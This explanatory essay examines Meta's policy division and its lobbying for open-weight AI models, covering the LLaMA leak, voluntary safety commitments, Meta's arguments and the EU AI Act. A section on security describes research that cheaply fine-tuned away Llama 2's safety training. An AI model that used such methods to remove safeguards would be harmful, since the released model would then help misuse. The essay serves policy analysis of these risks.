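# Meta Global Affairs and the company's lobbying for open-source AI

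## Meta's policy division and its turn to AI

Meta Platforms, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, also develops artificial intelligence. Its policy division, Global Affairs, represents the company before governments. Since 2023 the division has campaigned for what Meta calls open-source AI, arguing in Brussels, Washington and the US states that the law should not restrict AI models that anyone can download. Nick Clegg, a former deputy prime minister of the United Kingdom, ran the division until January 2025. Joel Kaplan, a Republican who had served in George W. Bush's White House, succeeded him and will leave in 2027. Under Kaplan, Meta refused to sign the European Union's Code of Practice for AI developers, and in 2026 it began to keep some of its own models closed.

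An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights, which its developer sets by training the model on data. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers use the model over the internet, while others publish them. An open-weight model is one whose weights people can download, whatever the licence allows and whether or not the developer discloses the training data. Meta usually calls such models "open source", but the Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the best-known definition of that term, also requires free use, the training code and detailed information about the data.

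Governments care about the distinction because it determines who controls a model after release. Dario Amodei, who runs the rival developer Anthropic, told a Senate hearing in July 2023 that a company hosting its own model can change it or cut off a user who abuses it (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). Once the weights are out, he said, "It's entirely out of your hands." Amodei had a commercial interest in making this point, but his description is accurate.

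### What the division does and who decides

Global Affairs lobbies legislators and officials, writes Meta's comments to regulators on proposed rules, and makes the company's case in public. A typical example is the *Statement of Neil Potts* (2023), in which a Meta vice president of public policy told a Senate forum on AI and elections how the company was guarding against misinformation and covert influence operations. Much of the division's work has nothing to do with AI. The achievement that stands out in *Joel Kaplan leaving Meta after 15 years as policy chief* (Allen, 2026) is the defence of personalised advertising, Meta's main business, against regulators around the world.

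The decision to publish a model's weights appears to lie with Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, who also controls a majority of the shareholders' votes. In 2023 he told senators under what conditions Meta might stop releasing its models. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he also set out the company's thinking in August 2026, when Meta released an open model called Muse Glimmer and promised developers access to a more powerful one, Muse Spark 1.2. The policy division defends a release policy that it does not set, so if Zuckerberg changes his mind, its lobbyists can be left arguing for something the company no longer fully practises.

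### From Clegg to Kaplan

Clegg joined in 2018 to lead policy and communications. The company was then called Facebook and was in the middle of the Cambridge Analytica scandal, over a political consultancy's use of Facebook users' data. In February 2022 Zuckerberg promoted Clegg to president of global affairs, which The Information interpreted as a signal to lawmakers that they should summon Clegg instead of Zuckerberg for questioning. The model was Microsoft, which had made its general counsel, Brad Smith, a president in charge of dealing with governments. Zuckerberg had talked to both Smith and Bill Gates about how that role worked.

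The arrangement held only partly for AI. Clegg did much of the public arguing, but two senators wrote to Zuckerberg in June 2023 to ask about a leaked Meta language model, and Zuckerberg went to the Senate in person that September.

Kaplan, a Harvard-trained lawyer and former Marine artillery officer, succeeded Clegg in January 2025. He had been Bush's deputy chief of staff before joining Facebook in 2011 and, in Allen's account, had built its US policy team from scratch. Meta's political position changed as Donald Trump prepared to return to office, and Kaplan helped the company build a strong relationship with the incoming administration. Within days of taking the job, he announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, which conservatives had long attacked. On open-weight models, he defended much the same position as Clegg.

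Clegg has since criticised the politics of that period, though more gently than many of Meta's opponents would. Interviewed for *Former Meta exec Nick Clegg* (Albergotti, 2025), he praised Zuckerberg but said Meta "needs to do more on the why" of its AI effort. He also rejected the belief, common in Washington and increasingly in Silicon Valley, that the United States can win a technology race with China and go on dominating. His book of that year, *How to Save the Internet*, warns that American protectionism over AI will push allies to build their own industries, many of them with Chinese help. By June 2026 Clegg was more direct about the technology executives who had lined up behind Trump at the inauguration. In Computer Weekly's *Why Big Tech should not play at politics*, he argued that Americans are evenly split over whether companies like Meta censor too much or too little, so a company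 that handles speech is better off siding with neither camp. He did not name Kaplan, but it is hard to read his argument as anything but a criticism of the course Meta took after he left.

On 20 October 2026, Allen reported that Kaplan would leave the following year. *Meta shifts policy chief ahead of US midterm elections* (Hoffman, 2026) reported the news alongside forecasts of Democratic gains in November, which could bring technology companies more scrutiny. A Republican with good connections to Trump is less useful to Meta when Democrats control Congress, though neither Meta nor Kaplan gave that as the reason for his departure.

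Kaplan stays into 2027 for the handover, and several people share the work:

- Dina Powell McCormick, Meta's president and vice chairman, adds external affairs to a portfolio that already includes joint charge of Meta Compute, the company's programme for building AI infrastructure.
- C.J. Mahoney, chief legal officer since January 2026 and a former trade official under Trump, takes on policy responsibilities. Mahoney recently led Meta's settlement with 52 state and territorial attorneys general over teenagers' safety on social media.
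- Brian Rice, once an aide to the Democrat John Kerry, runs US government affairs, a post he gained earlier in 2026.
- Tucker Bounds, a former spokesman for the Republican senator John McCain, has headed communications and public affairs since September.

### The LLaMA leak and the senators' letter

AI became a political problem for Meta in early 2023, when a restricted release of its language models leaked. In February the company announced LLaMA, a family of models with up to 65 billion weights. Meta offered them under a non-commercial licence to academics, people in government and civil society, and industrial research laboratories, approving applicants case by case. Within days someone had put the weights on the file-sharing network BitTorrent, and a user of the message board 4chan shared the link.

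In a statement to Vice for *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, a Meta spokesperson defended the release strategy, saying that it "allows us to balance responsibility and openness". Meanwhile, Meta was sending takedown requests. In one, to the code-hosting site GitHub, Meta described a posted copy of the model as an unauthorised distribution of its property and a copyright infringement. At this point Meta was defending access for researchers it had vetted, a much narrower position than the one it later took to governments.

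On 6 June Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Zuckerberg on behalf of the Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law (US Senate 2023). They granted that outside researchers can find flaws in an open model and help fix them, and that closing the field to all but a few companies would entrench those companies. But they wrote that Meta "should have known" that the weights would spread, and that it appeared to have done no meaningful risk assessment beforehand. As an example, they said that ChatGPT refused to write a note in which the author pretends to be someone's son and begs for money, while LLaMA wrote it.

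The senators asked Meta nine questions and set a deadline of 15 June. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved and how it had vetted them, what it had done to stop the weights spreading, how it was tracking misuse, and whether it had trained LLaMA on its users' data. Their sixth question, which has mattered most since, was whether Meta had any policy for deciding that a model should not be available to the public, for instance because it was too capable at particular tasks.

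Some researchers thought the senators had overreacted. Christopher Manning, director of the Stanford AI Lab, told VentureBeat that LLaMA was smaller and weaker than the leading closed models and that its release was not "an unacceptable risk". He also pointed out that a government-backed institute in the United Arab Emirates had just released a better model, so withholding LLaMA would have changed little. This is a fair answer about the harm LLaMA could do, but it does not address the senators' question about procedure, which would matter more for each stronger model released later.

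Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter, but at a staff meeting that week he reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science in AI. Neither side seems to have published any written reply to the nine questions. By mid-June, VentureBeat was reporting that Meta planned to make its models available for commercial use, and on 18 July, six weeks after the letter, the company released Llama 2, free for researchers and most businesses. This time Meta had chosen openness, and Clegg defended the decision on radio and television. In LBC's *Talk of AI dangers has ‘run ahead of the technology’* (2023), he calls the fears about open models exaggerated. A week after the release, in the hearing that Hendrix transcribed, Blumenthal conceded that Llama 2 came with more documentation of its safety work, but he still suspected that Meta's business interests were driving the decision.

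### What Meta promised, and to whom

Three days after Llama 2 came out, Meta and six other companies accepted eight voluntary commitments from the Biden administration, listed in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Meta agreed to have staff and outsiders attack its models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), and to publish reports on what the models could and could not safely do. It also agreed to share information about risks with governments and other companies, reward outsiders who reported flaws, develop ways of marking AI-generated images and sound, and protect its unreleased weights from theft. The remaining promises, on research into social risks and on using AI for problems such as cancer and climate change, were too general to test.

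The terms were lenient for open-weight developers. Where the commitments mentioned particular models, they covered only those more powerful overall than anything then on the market, including GPT-4. This excluded Llama 2, which was weaker than GPT-4. The promise about weights concerned "proprietary and unreleased" ones, so a company could deliberately publish its weights without breaking it. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023) immediately noted that the text did not say who would audit the companies or hold them to account, and Blumenthal called the commitments "unspecific and unenforceable".

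Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, later tried to check compliance from outside the companies. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each of 16 signatories had met them. Meta scored at least 60% overall, against an average of 53%, but it and ten other companies scored 0% on the security of their model weights. A zero means the researchers found no adequate public documentation. Because a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences against theft, the score is weak evidence that Meta's security was poor. It is better evidence that the public could not tell how well Meta protected its weights, which had already leaked once.

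The Senate's AI Insight Forum of 13 September 2023 was a closed meeting that placed no obligations on Meta. Fortune (2023) reported Senator Elizabeth Warren's complaint that the senators sat there and asked no questions, and observed that the executives' advice largely tracked their companies' interests. In *Mark Zuckerberg’s Remarks at AI Forum*, Zuckerberg (2023) partly answered the senators' sixth question. He said that Meta were "not zealots" about open source and would "reconsider this approach" if AI systems came close to superintelligence. He did not propose a test for when that point had arrived, or anyone outside Meta to apply it.

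Governments then discussed the subject at a series of international summits. Around the time of the first, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, Fortune (2023) described Clegg as one of a minority of technology executives playing down the panic about AI. Meta nonetheless published an account of its safety policies at the British government's request, and it joined other developers in supporting a role for governments in testing the next generation of models before release. Their statement of intent included no penalties and did not require developers to wait for the test results.

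At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Meta went further by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories agreed to publish a framework naming the level of severe risk they would not tolerate, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep the risk below that level. Each company chose its own thresholds. Meta published its framework in February 2025, days before the next summit, in Paris. It covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Under it, Meta would not release a model that would significantly help someone carry out one of the catastrophes it described until the risk had been reduced, and would stop developing a model that would uniquely enable one. The framework was a written answer to Blumenthal and Hawley, who had asked twenty months earlier when Meta would consider a model too dangerous to publish. Meta still judges for itself whether a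 model meets those thresholds. The Paris summit did not add to the companies' commitments, since its closing declaration was for governments to sign.

Meta has also joined a voluntary scheme that the Trump administration set up in 2026 to review the security risks of leading models before release. The terms Meta agreed to are unknown because only participating companies may see the framework, according to the AI Now Institute's page on the scheme.

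Meta and IBM founded the AI Alliance in December 2023 with more than 50 universities, companies and public bodies, including AMD, Intel and NASA, to support open development of AI. The members said they would build shared tools for testing models, encourage open models and train people to use them. They also planned to produce material for the public and policymakers on the benefits and risks of AI. Membership did not limit what Meta could release, but it gave the company allies who could argue for openness alongside it, many of whom had no stake in its advertising business.

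## Meta's case for open-weight models and the objections to it

Meta has set out its case for open-weight models in several texts over three years. The main early ones are the announcement of Llama 2 in July 2023, a comment of March 2024 to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department), and Zuckerberg's letter of July 2024, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. Clegg's *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* added a national security argument in November 2024, and Zuckerberg restated the whole position in August 2026 in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. Together they make roughly this argument:

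1. When anyone can examine a model, more people find its faults and fix them, so open models become safer than closed ones.
2. Criminals will use open models too, but governments and large companies have more computing power and can use the same models to stop them.
3. Open weights prevent a few companies from controlling AI.
4. The world will build on open models whatever the United States does, and it is better for America and its allies if those models are American.
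5. Meta can afford to give models away, because it does not live by selling access to them and does not want to depend on a rival's.

Conclusion: governments should not restrict the release of weights.

Unlike the other points, the one about Meta's business is a reason to believe that Meta will keep publishing open weights, not a reason for a government to permit them.

### Security through scrutiny

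When Meta released Llama 2, it said developers and researchers would stress-test the model and solve problems as a community. In a 2024 letter, Zuckerberg compared Llama to Linux, the open-source operating system that displaced the closed versions of Unix sold by large companies. In 2026 he argued that open-source systems have proven more secure because more people can spot vulnerabilities and users can easily upgrade to the latest version.

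The comparison holds for finding faults but not for fixing them. When someone finds a security flaw in Linux, the maintainers publish a patch, and nearly every user has a reason to install it. A fraudster using an old model has no reason to replace it with one that refuses to help, and Meta cannot recall the copy. Amodei made this point to the Senate in 2023. Outside researchers learn more from a model they can take apart than from one they can only query, but what they learn improves the next release, not the copies people already have.

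Anyone who holds a model's weights can also remove its safeguards. A chat model learns to refuse dangerous requests in a late stage of training, and further training can undo this. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, did this to Llama 2's chat models with a single graphics processor and less than $200 per model. They used a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. Afterwards, the largest model refused fewer than 1% of the harmful requests on two sets of test questions and was about as capable as before. An attacker could also skip this step, because Meta had published the base versions of Llama 2, which had no safety training.

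Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told Time magazine in February 2024 that if someone built a badly behaved AI, smarter and better-behaved ones would take it down, much as the police deal with criminals. If he is right, it matters less that safeguards fail, but his defence of open-weight models then depends on the better-behaved AIs winning.

### Defenders with more computing power

In his 2024 letter, Zuckerberg gave the reasoning behind LeCun's confidence. Meta already polices its social networks with stronger AI systems than spammers and scammers use. He argued that if AI is widely deployed, large institutions can check small bad actors in the same way.

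The 2026 essay expanded this into a general theory of balance of power. Zuckerberg writes that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is today. Likewise, one person with a superhuman hacking system could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would use it to secure their own systems first. He argues that defenders will get more out of the same models because they have more computing power, and that they will sometimes have better models too. As an example, he says Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, had recently relied on open models to patch vulnerabilities during a security incident.

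This argument is most plausible in computer security, because defenders can search their own code for holes before attackers do. Even there, big companies and governments own most of the computing power, and a small hospital with an old network may lack the staff to install a fix written by someone else's AI.

The argument is much less convincing for biological weapons, because a pathogen is no less harmful when the authorities own more processors. Meta partly concedes this, since the essay's remedies for biological risk are mostly physical: tighter control of dangerous materials and faster approval of treatments. Zuckerberg adds that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and rarely have, and that Meta should change its strategy if harmful examples begin to appear. That plan is reasonable for a model kept on Meta's own servers, but if Meta has already published the weights,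 it can't do anything about the model by the time those examples appear.

One could also accept the whole balance-of-power argument and still think that Meta should keep its weights to itself. Zuckerberg wants everyone to have access to superintelligence, mainly through personal agents that Meta would provide, and a closed model offered free to billions of people would satisfy that. His best reply would be that people who depend on Meta's servers can't check Meta, while people with their own copy of the model can. But the essay devotes little space to open models, which the 2024 letter had made the main way of spreading power.

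### Marginal risk and the NTIA report

Suppose a fraudster uses Llama to write a convincing email that appears to come from a bank. The harm is real, but the open model may have added very little to it, because he could have written the email himself or asked a closed chatbot for it without mentioning the fraud. The marginal-risk test measures only the danger that publishing the weights adds, given closed models, search engines and everything else a criminal can already use.

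*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a procedure for assessing how much risk open models add. An analyst first names a specific threat, then estimates how serious it already is without open models and how well existing defences cope. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models make the threat worse, asks how hard the extra risk would be to defend against, and states the assumptions behind the answer. For several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons, Kapoor and colleagues found too little research to show how much risk open models added.

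Meta's comment to NTIA took a similar approach, urging the agency to weigh what open models add to existing risks. President Biden had directed the agency to study the question in his executive order on AI, and it published its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, in July 2024. NTIA adopted this marginal-risk test and concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights at that time, but it declined to rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government collect evidence on the risks, compare it with thresholds for concern, and keep the ability to act if a model crossed them. Meta got the immediate result it wanted, but NTIA limited its conclusion to the models of 2024 and did not adopt a general principle against restrictions.

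The test becomes weaker over time because each published model adds to what criminals can already use, which raises the baseline for judging the next one. A long series of releases could each add very little and together add a great deal, without any developer failing the test. Any developer that is behind the leader could also repeat Manning's defence of the original LLaMA, which was that a lab in the Emirates had just released something better.

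Meta included a version of this reasoning in its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, which promises to stop developing a model that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. On a natural reading, the promise applies only if attackers could not cause the catastrophe with tools they already have. If so, a rival's reckless release would make the rule less likely to apply to a Meta model.

### Competition and Meta's own interest

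In his 2024 letter, Zuckerberg gave developers several practical reasons to prefer open weights. They can train a model further on their own data without sending the data to anyone, and they can keep using it if the supplier changes its prices or terms. He also wrote that running the largest Llama model on one's own machines costs about half as much as using OpenAI's GPT-4o. LeCun had made a political argument in October 2023, warning that if regulation eliminated open-source AI, a few companies on the US West Coast and in China would control what everyone reads and sees.

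These benefits are real, and the senators who criticised LLaMA had acknowledged the political one. But Meta is itself one of the West Coast companies in question.

Zuckerberg was open about what Meta stood to gain. For years Apple had limited what Meta's apps could do on the iPhone, and he did not want another company to do the same with AI. If developers everywhere built on Llama, Meta would benefit from their tools and improvements. Giving the model away would cost little, he said, because selling access to models "isn't our business model".

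That account was incomplete even then, because a court filing in a copyright case against Meta showed that the company takes a share of the revenue some hosts earn from running Llama for customers, according to *Meta has revenue sharing agreements with Llama AI model hosts, filing reveals* (2025). The share may well have been trivial beside Meta's advertising income. But the August 2026 essay describes a larger change, in which Meta will offer free versions and auction extra computing power to people who want more. A company that charges people to use its best model has a commercial reason not to publish the weights, and Zuckerberg had said Meta had no such reason.

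### American influence and Chinese users

In a November 2024 post, Clegg predicted that, as with Linux and Android, a global standard for open AI models would emerge "whether the United States engages or not". He argued that industry and finance around the world would then run on it, so the standard should be American. To show what Llama could do for the country, he announced that US defence and security agencies and their contractors could use it. Partners included Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. Oracle was using Llama to summarise aircraft maintenance documents, and Scale AI was adapting it to plan operations and identify adversaries' weak points.

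Three days earlier, Reuters (2024) had published *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama*. Researchers from several Chinese institutions, two of them under the People's Liberation Army's main research academy, had built ChatBIT by adapting a 13-billion-parameter Llama model to answer questions on military matters. Llama's terms of use banned military applications, and Meta told Reuters that any use by the Chinese army was unauthorised. Meta was right, but such a ban can do little against a foreign army.

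Meta's other, better reply was that one outdated American model was irrelevant when China was investing more than a trillion dollars in the technology. ChatBIT was a modest system, trained on only about 100,000 military dialogues, and nobody showed that it had given China an ability it lacked. In July, Zuckerberg had argued more generally that China would get closed models too, because its spies are good and a model's weights fit on a thumb drive, so closing American models would mainly hurt startups and universities. But publishing the weights spares China a theft that takes effort, might fail, and can be made harder with better security.

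By 2026 the contest for influence looked quite different from the one Clegg had described, and the standard he predicted may well be emerging from Chinese laboratories. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) estimated that without two American releases that October, Chinese companies would have had more than twenty open-weight models better than the best Western one. One of the two, Meta's Muse Spark Open, cut the American deficit roughly in half.

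Meta now treats Chinese use of its models as a benefit. Alexandr Wang, who leads its AI work, expects developers in China to use Muse Spark Open and thinks it good if foreigners adopt the principles built into it (Kitson 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). Zuckerberg also supports export controls on advanced chips. Together, these positions would deny China the hardware but let it have the models. That makes sense if computing power decides the race and if the models carry American values that survive retraining. The experiments on Llama 2 give some reason to doubt the second condition.

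### Whether the models are open source

The Open Source Initiative defines free use to mean that anyone may use the software for any purpose without asking permission. Its definition of open-source AI, published in October 2024, also requires developers to describe the training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

Llama fails on both counts. Its licence requires any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out to ask Meta for permission, which in practice affects only a handful of giant competitors. A separate policy bans certain uses, and Meta has not described the training data in nearly the detail required. Meta responded to the 2024 definition by saying that no single definition of open-source AI exists and that older ones do not fit the complexity of modern models. This argument has some merit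 on data, since even open-source experts disagreed over how much a developer should have to disclose. But technical complexity does not explain the limits on who may use the model.

The Muse Model License, under which Meta released Muse Spark Open, places its main commercial limit on companies that sell the model as a hosted service. According to Riley (2026), in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*, these companies need a separate agreement with Meta once their gross revenue passes $20 million over 12 months. Developers may adapt the model or build it into their own software without paying. Products must carry the label "Built with Muse Spark Open", and the license prohibits military and critical infrastructure uses.

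The Llama limit kept out a few huge rivals, but a $20 million limit reaches many ordinary cloud companies. It covers running the model for paying customers, the one activity that competes with Meta's own sales of model access. This suggests that the licence now protects Meta's income as well as its strategic position.

Muse Glimmer, the smaller model that Meta released in August 2026, comes much closer to the definition. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) lists its licence as Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no limits on who may use the model or for what. The definition also has requirements for code and data, which a licence on the weights does not meet. Meta accurately called Muse Spark Open "open-weight" when announcing it. The older label, "open source", still matters in law because the EU's AI Act relaxes some rules for open-source models.

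### The retreat and partial return

Meta began to qualify its position well before it kept a model closed. In July 2025, a year after his letter on open source, Zuckerberg wrote in a second letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs, and kept the weights private. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) described this as a clean break with Llama, which had a middling reception, though Zuckerberg said that the Muse family would include open models later. In May, Wang said that Muse Spark was unsuitable for open release.

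Meta returned to open weights in two steps. On 10 August, the day of Zuckerberg's essay, it published Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-weight model made by distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. It also promised open weights for Muse Spark 1.2. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* attributed the change to the market, where running AI had become expensive and businesses wanted models they could control. On 15 October Meta released Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion weights. It had introduced a stronger model, Muse Wonder, that same week but kept it closed.

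Within five months, Meta went from calling Muse Spark unsuitable for open release to publishing the weights of a later version. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) partly explains this change. Because it planned to publish the weights, Meta gave the model additional safety training. It also tested the model under the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, its current rules for releasing models. Meta reported that the model met the thresholds for release and published detailed results in an accompanying document. It said the full evaluation report would be "available soon".

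This is thin support for an irreversible decision. A developer can still correct a closed model after a late report, but anyone could get the weights of Muse Spark Open before outsiders could read its full evaluation. The extra training is also the first thing an attacker would try to undo. The most useful test would measure how dangerous the model is after someone has retrained it to stop refusing, and the announcement does not mention one.

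Another explanation, which Meta has not offered, is that Muse Spark's abilities became less unusual. Two Chinese laboratories released strong open models over the summer, Kimi K3 in July and GLM 5.3 in August. In the benchmark results that Riley reports, both scored higher than Muse Spark Open on a coding test, with Kimi K3 at 85 and Meta's model at 76.4. Publishing a coding model in October therefore added less marginal risk than it would have in May. The argument is weaker for tasks that involve operating other software, where Muse Spark Open scored 89.2 and beat every rival Meta listed. Neither test measures misuse, so the scores are only a rough guide to risk.

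Meta's decision to keep Muse Wonder closed is harder to reconcile with the case it has made to governments. According to Kitson, Wang gives security as one reason Meta generally does not open its most advanced models. But if public scrutiny made models safer on balance, security would be a reason to publish Muse Wonder. Meta can still consistently demand that the law leave open models alone, since a company can defend a freedom it does not always use. Its practice is closer to its critics' recommendation to hold back the strongest model and publish a weaker one after extra checks. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* that European law happens to reward the same split.

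Zuckerberg also writes in his essay that Meta's independent directors will approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release meets them, because it is in nobody's interest for him to decide alone. This is more than he offered the Senate in 2023, but shareholders elect the directors, and Zuckerberg has most of the shareholder votes.

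## Lobbying on the EU AI Act and the refusal to sign the Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act treats open-source models more leniently than closed ones, except for the most powerful models. Meta has opposed the law's application through a 2024 campaign that was mainly about privacy law, and by refusing in July 2025 to sign the Code of Practice, the EU's voluntary guide to meeting the Act's duties.

### What the Act gave open models

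In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a version of the Act that put duties on developers of large general models, including open-source ones. Later that month more than 150 executives, including Meta's Yann LeCun, published an open letter against it. They warned that compliance costs would drive AI companies out of Europe, and asked lawmakers to write broad principles into the Act and leave the details to a specialist body.

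Open-source developers did better in the final text, which negotiators agreed on that December. The text covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of tasks and which other companies can build into products. The strictest duties apply to models with systemic risk. The law presumes such risk if training took more than 10^25 computing operations, though a developer can argue that its model is an exception.

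| Duty | Ordinary model | Open-source model | Systemic-risk model, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Documentation for companies building on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security | No | No | Yes |

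The exemption therefore saves a developer some paperwork. It doesn't cover the requirements on copyright or training data, and Constantin (2026) observed in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that it stops applying at about the level of a frontier model.

### Which licences qualify

In July 2025, the European Commission issued guidance on what counts as open source under the Act. Muse Spark Open is a good test case for that definition.

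1. *The developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use.* Meta did this, so the model passes.
2. *The licence must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model without paying.* The guidance rules out licences that require a separate commercial agreement for particular uses. Larger companies that sell Muse Spark Open as a hosted service need exactly such an agreement, so the model fails. Meta itself described the licence as having "limited commercial terms".
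3. *Any limits on use must be proportionate safety measures.* Meta's ban on military use might pass, but this no longer matters after the second step.
4. *The model must not pose systemic risk.* A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per active weight for each token, or fragment of data. Muse Spark Open uses 42 billion of its weights at a time, so it would cross the line at about 40 trillion tokens. Meta trained Llama 4 Scout, a much smaller model, on roughly that many in 2025. Muse Spark Open has probably crossed it too.

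A more generous licence would therefore probably not help Meta here. The smaller Muse Glimmer, with its standard open-source licence, has a much better claim to the exemption.

### The campaign of 2024

Meta's most vocal European campaign began with a dispute over data. In June 2024 the company said it wanted to train Llama on its European users' public posts so that the model would better reflect their languages and culture, as ABC News' *Facebook owner Meta seeks to train AI model on European data* reported. Privacy campaigners filed complaints in eleven countries, objecting that Meta would use people's posts unless they opted out, instead of asking first.

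Within days the Irish Data Protection Commission, Meta's lead privacy regulator in the EU, asked the company to wait. Meta complied but called the request "a step backwards for European innovation", according to Tech Monitor. It also postponed the launch of its Meta AI assistant in Europe, saying that without local data it could only offer a second-rate product.

In July Meta went further and said it would withhold its coming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU. It blamed European regulators' unpredictability in applying the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, rather than the AI Act. Meta still planned to release the models in Britain, whose privacy law is nearly identical, because it found the regulators there more predictable. This supports Meta's complaint about enforcement but weakens any claim that the text of the law made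 a release impossible.

The *USE POLICY* for Llama 3.2 denied rights to the multimodal models to anyone living in the EU and any company based mainly there, but made an exception for people using a finished product. A start-up in Berlin therefore could not build on the models, though people there could use an American company's app that contained one. The ban most hurt the European developers whom Meta said open models would help. Meta kept the clause for Llama 4 in April 2025, when it mattered more because every model in that family was multimodal.

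In September 2024 Meta and a group of mostly European companies, including Spotify and Ericsson, published an open letter warning that Europe would miss out on open and multimodal AI. They asked for quick, consistent decisions on using European data for training. In GZERO Media's *Meta and Co. ask EU to sync on AI laws*, Scott Wallsten, president of the Technology Policy Institute, an American think tank, said he found the letter confusing because the signatories complained of inconsistent rules without explaining the inconsistency. He also noted that Meta was the only big name in AI to sign. Clegg took Meta's case to the Irish prime minister as well, an obvious choice because Meta's European headquarters are in Dublin and its lead privacy regulator is Irish.

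Meta won most of the data dispute. In December 2024 the EU's privacy regulators jointly said that a company could in principle train AI on personal data without consent, if it had a legitimate interest that people's rights did not outweigh. The following April, in *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025), Meta announced that it would train on adults' public posts and comments, and on their conversations with Meta AI. Fortune (2025) noted that Meta was resuming work it had paused the previous year.

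The Irish regulator did not stop the training this time. It said, according to the Law Society Gazette's *Meta to report to DPC on AI-model training*, that Meta had improved its notices to users and made the objection forms easier to use. A German court refused a consumer group's request for an injunction in May 2025, and training began that month, after a delay of about eleven months. Users got a better way to opt out, but the campaigners did not win their main demand, that Meta ask users first.

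### Kaplan's statement

The Commission published the Code of Practice on 10 July 2025, three weeks before the Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect. Eight days later Kaplan announced on LinkedIn that Meta would not sign it, writing that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI." Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025) reported the post the same day.

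In his statement, he said that Meta had carefully reviewed the Code and found that it created legal uncertainties for developers and included "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". According to the text in TipRanks, he cited a letter in which 44 large European businesses, including Airbus and BNP, had asked the Commission to "Stop the Clock" on the Act. He said Meta shared their concern that this overreach would throttle the development and use of advanced models in Europe and stunt European companies hoping to build on them.

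Kaplan did not identify any measure that was uncertain or excessive. The companies he cited had instead asked for a two-year delay to parts of the Act itself. Mistral, the French AI developer, backed that request but still signed the Code.

### The Code against the Act

The Code has three chapters, and a company may sign them separately.

The transparency chapter has a standard form where developers record how they built a model, how much computing power and energy it took, and how others may use it. They give this information to regulators on request and part of it to companies building on the model. The Act already requires nearly all of this, so there is little overreach in this chapter.

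The copyright chapter is more contentious. Signatories promise not to get around paywalls when they collect material from the web, to avoid sites that courts or public authorities have identified as persistent pirates, and to obey machine-readable instructions not to use a work for training. The Act expressly requires developers to have a policy for respecting such opt-outs, and a duty to follow copyright law presumably rules out piracy. But the Act does not mention two other commitments in the chapter, which are to try to stop models from reproducing protected works and to provide a contact for complaints. Kaplan could reasonably call these additions, though both are modest.

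Meta had a stake in this chapter because authors in the United States were suing it for training Llama on books from pirate libraries. A judge had ruled largely in Meta's favour three weeks earlier. Kaplan did not mention the case, and whether it influenced the decision is unknown.

Only developers of systemic-risk models need the safety and security chapter. They write a framework setting out which risks they will accept, test each model against it, and send the results to the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules. Three of its measures bear on Kaplan's charge:

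- *Outside evaluators.* The Code generally expects independent experts to test a model as well as the developer's own staff. The Act requires testing, but its preamble allows it to be internal or external. Here the Code does ask for more, and this is probably Kaplan's best example.
- *Incident deadlines.* The Act tells developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Under the Code, a developer has two days to report a grave disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach. These deadlines are strict, but they make the duty more certain.
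- *Safeguards that survive retraining.* Signatories must make their safeguards robust against attempts to remove them, including by further training, and take into account how they release the model. This is the hardest measure for Meta, as the experiments on Llama 2 suggest. But the Act itself requires developers to reduce systemic risks that arise from a model's use, and criminals will use the altered version.

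The charge of overreach therefore has some basis in particular measures but not in the Code as a whole. The Code also makes allowances for open weights. For example, developers no longer have to protect a model from theft once they publish its weights.
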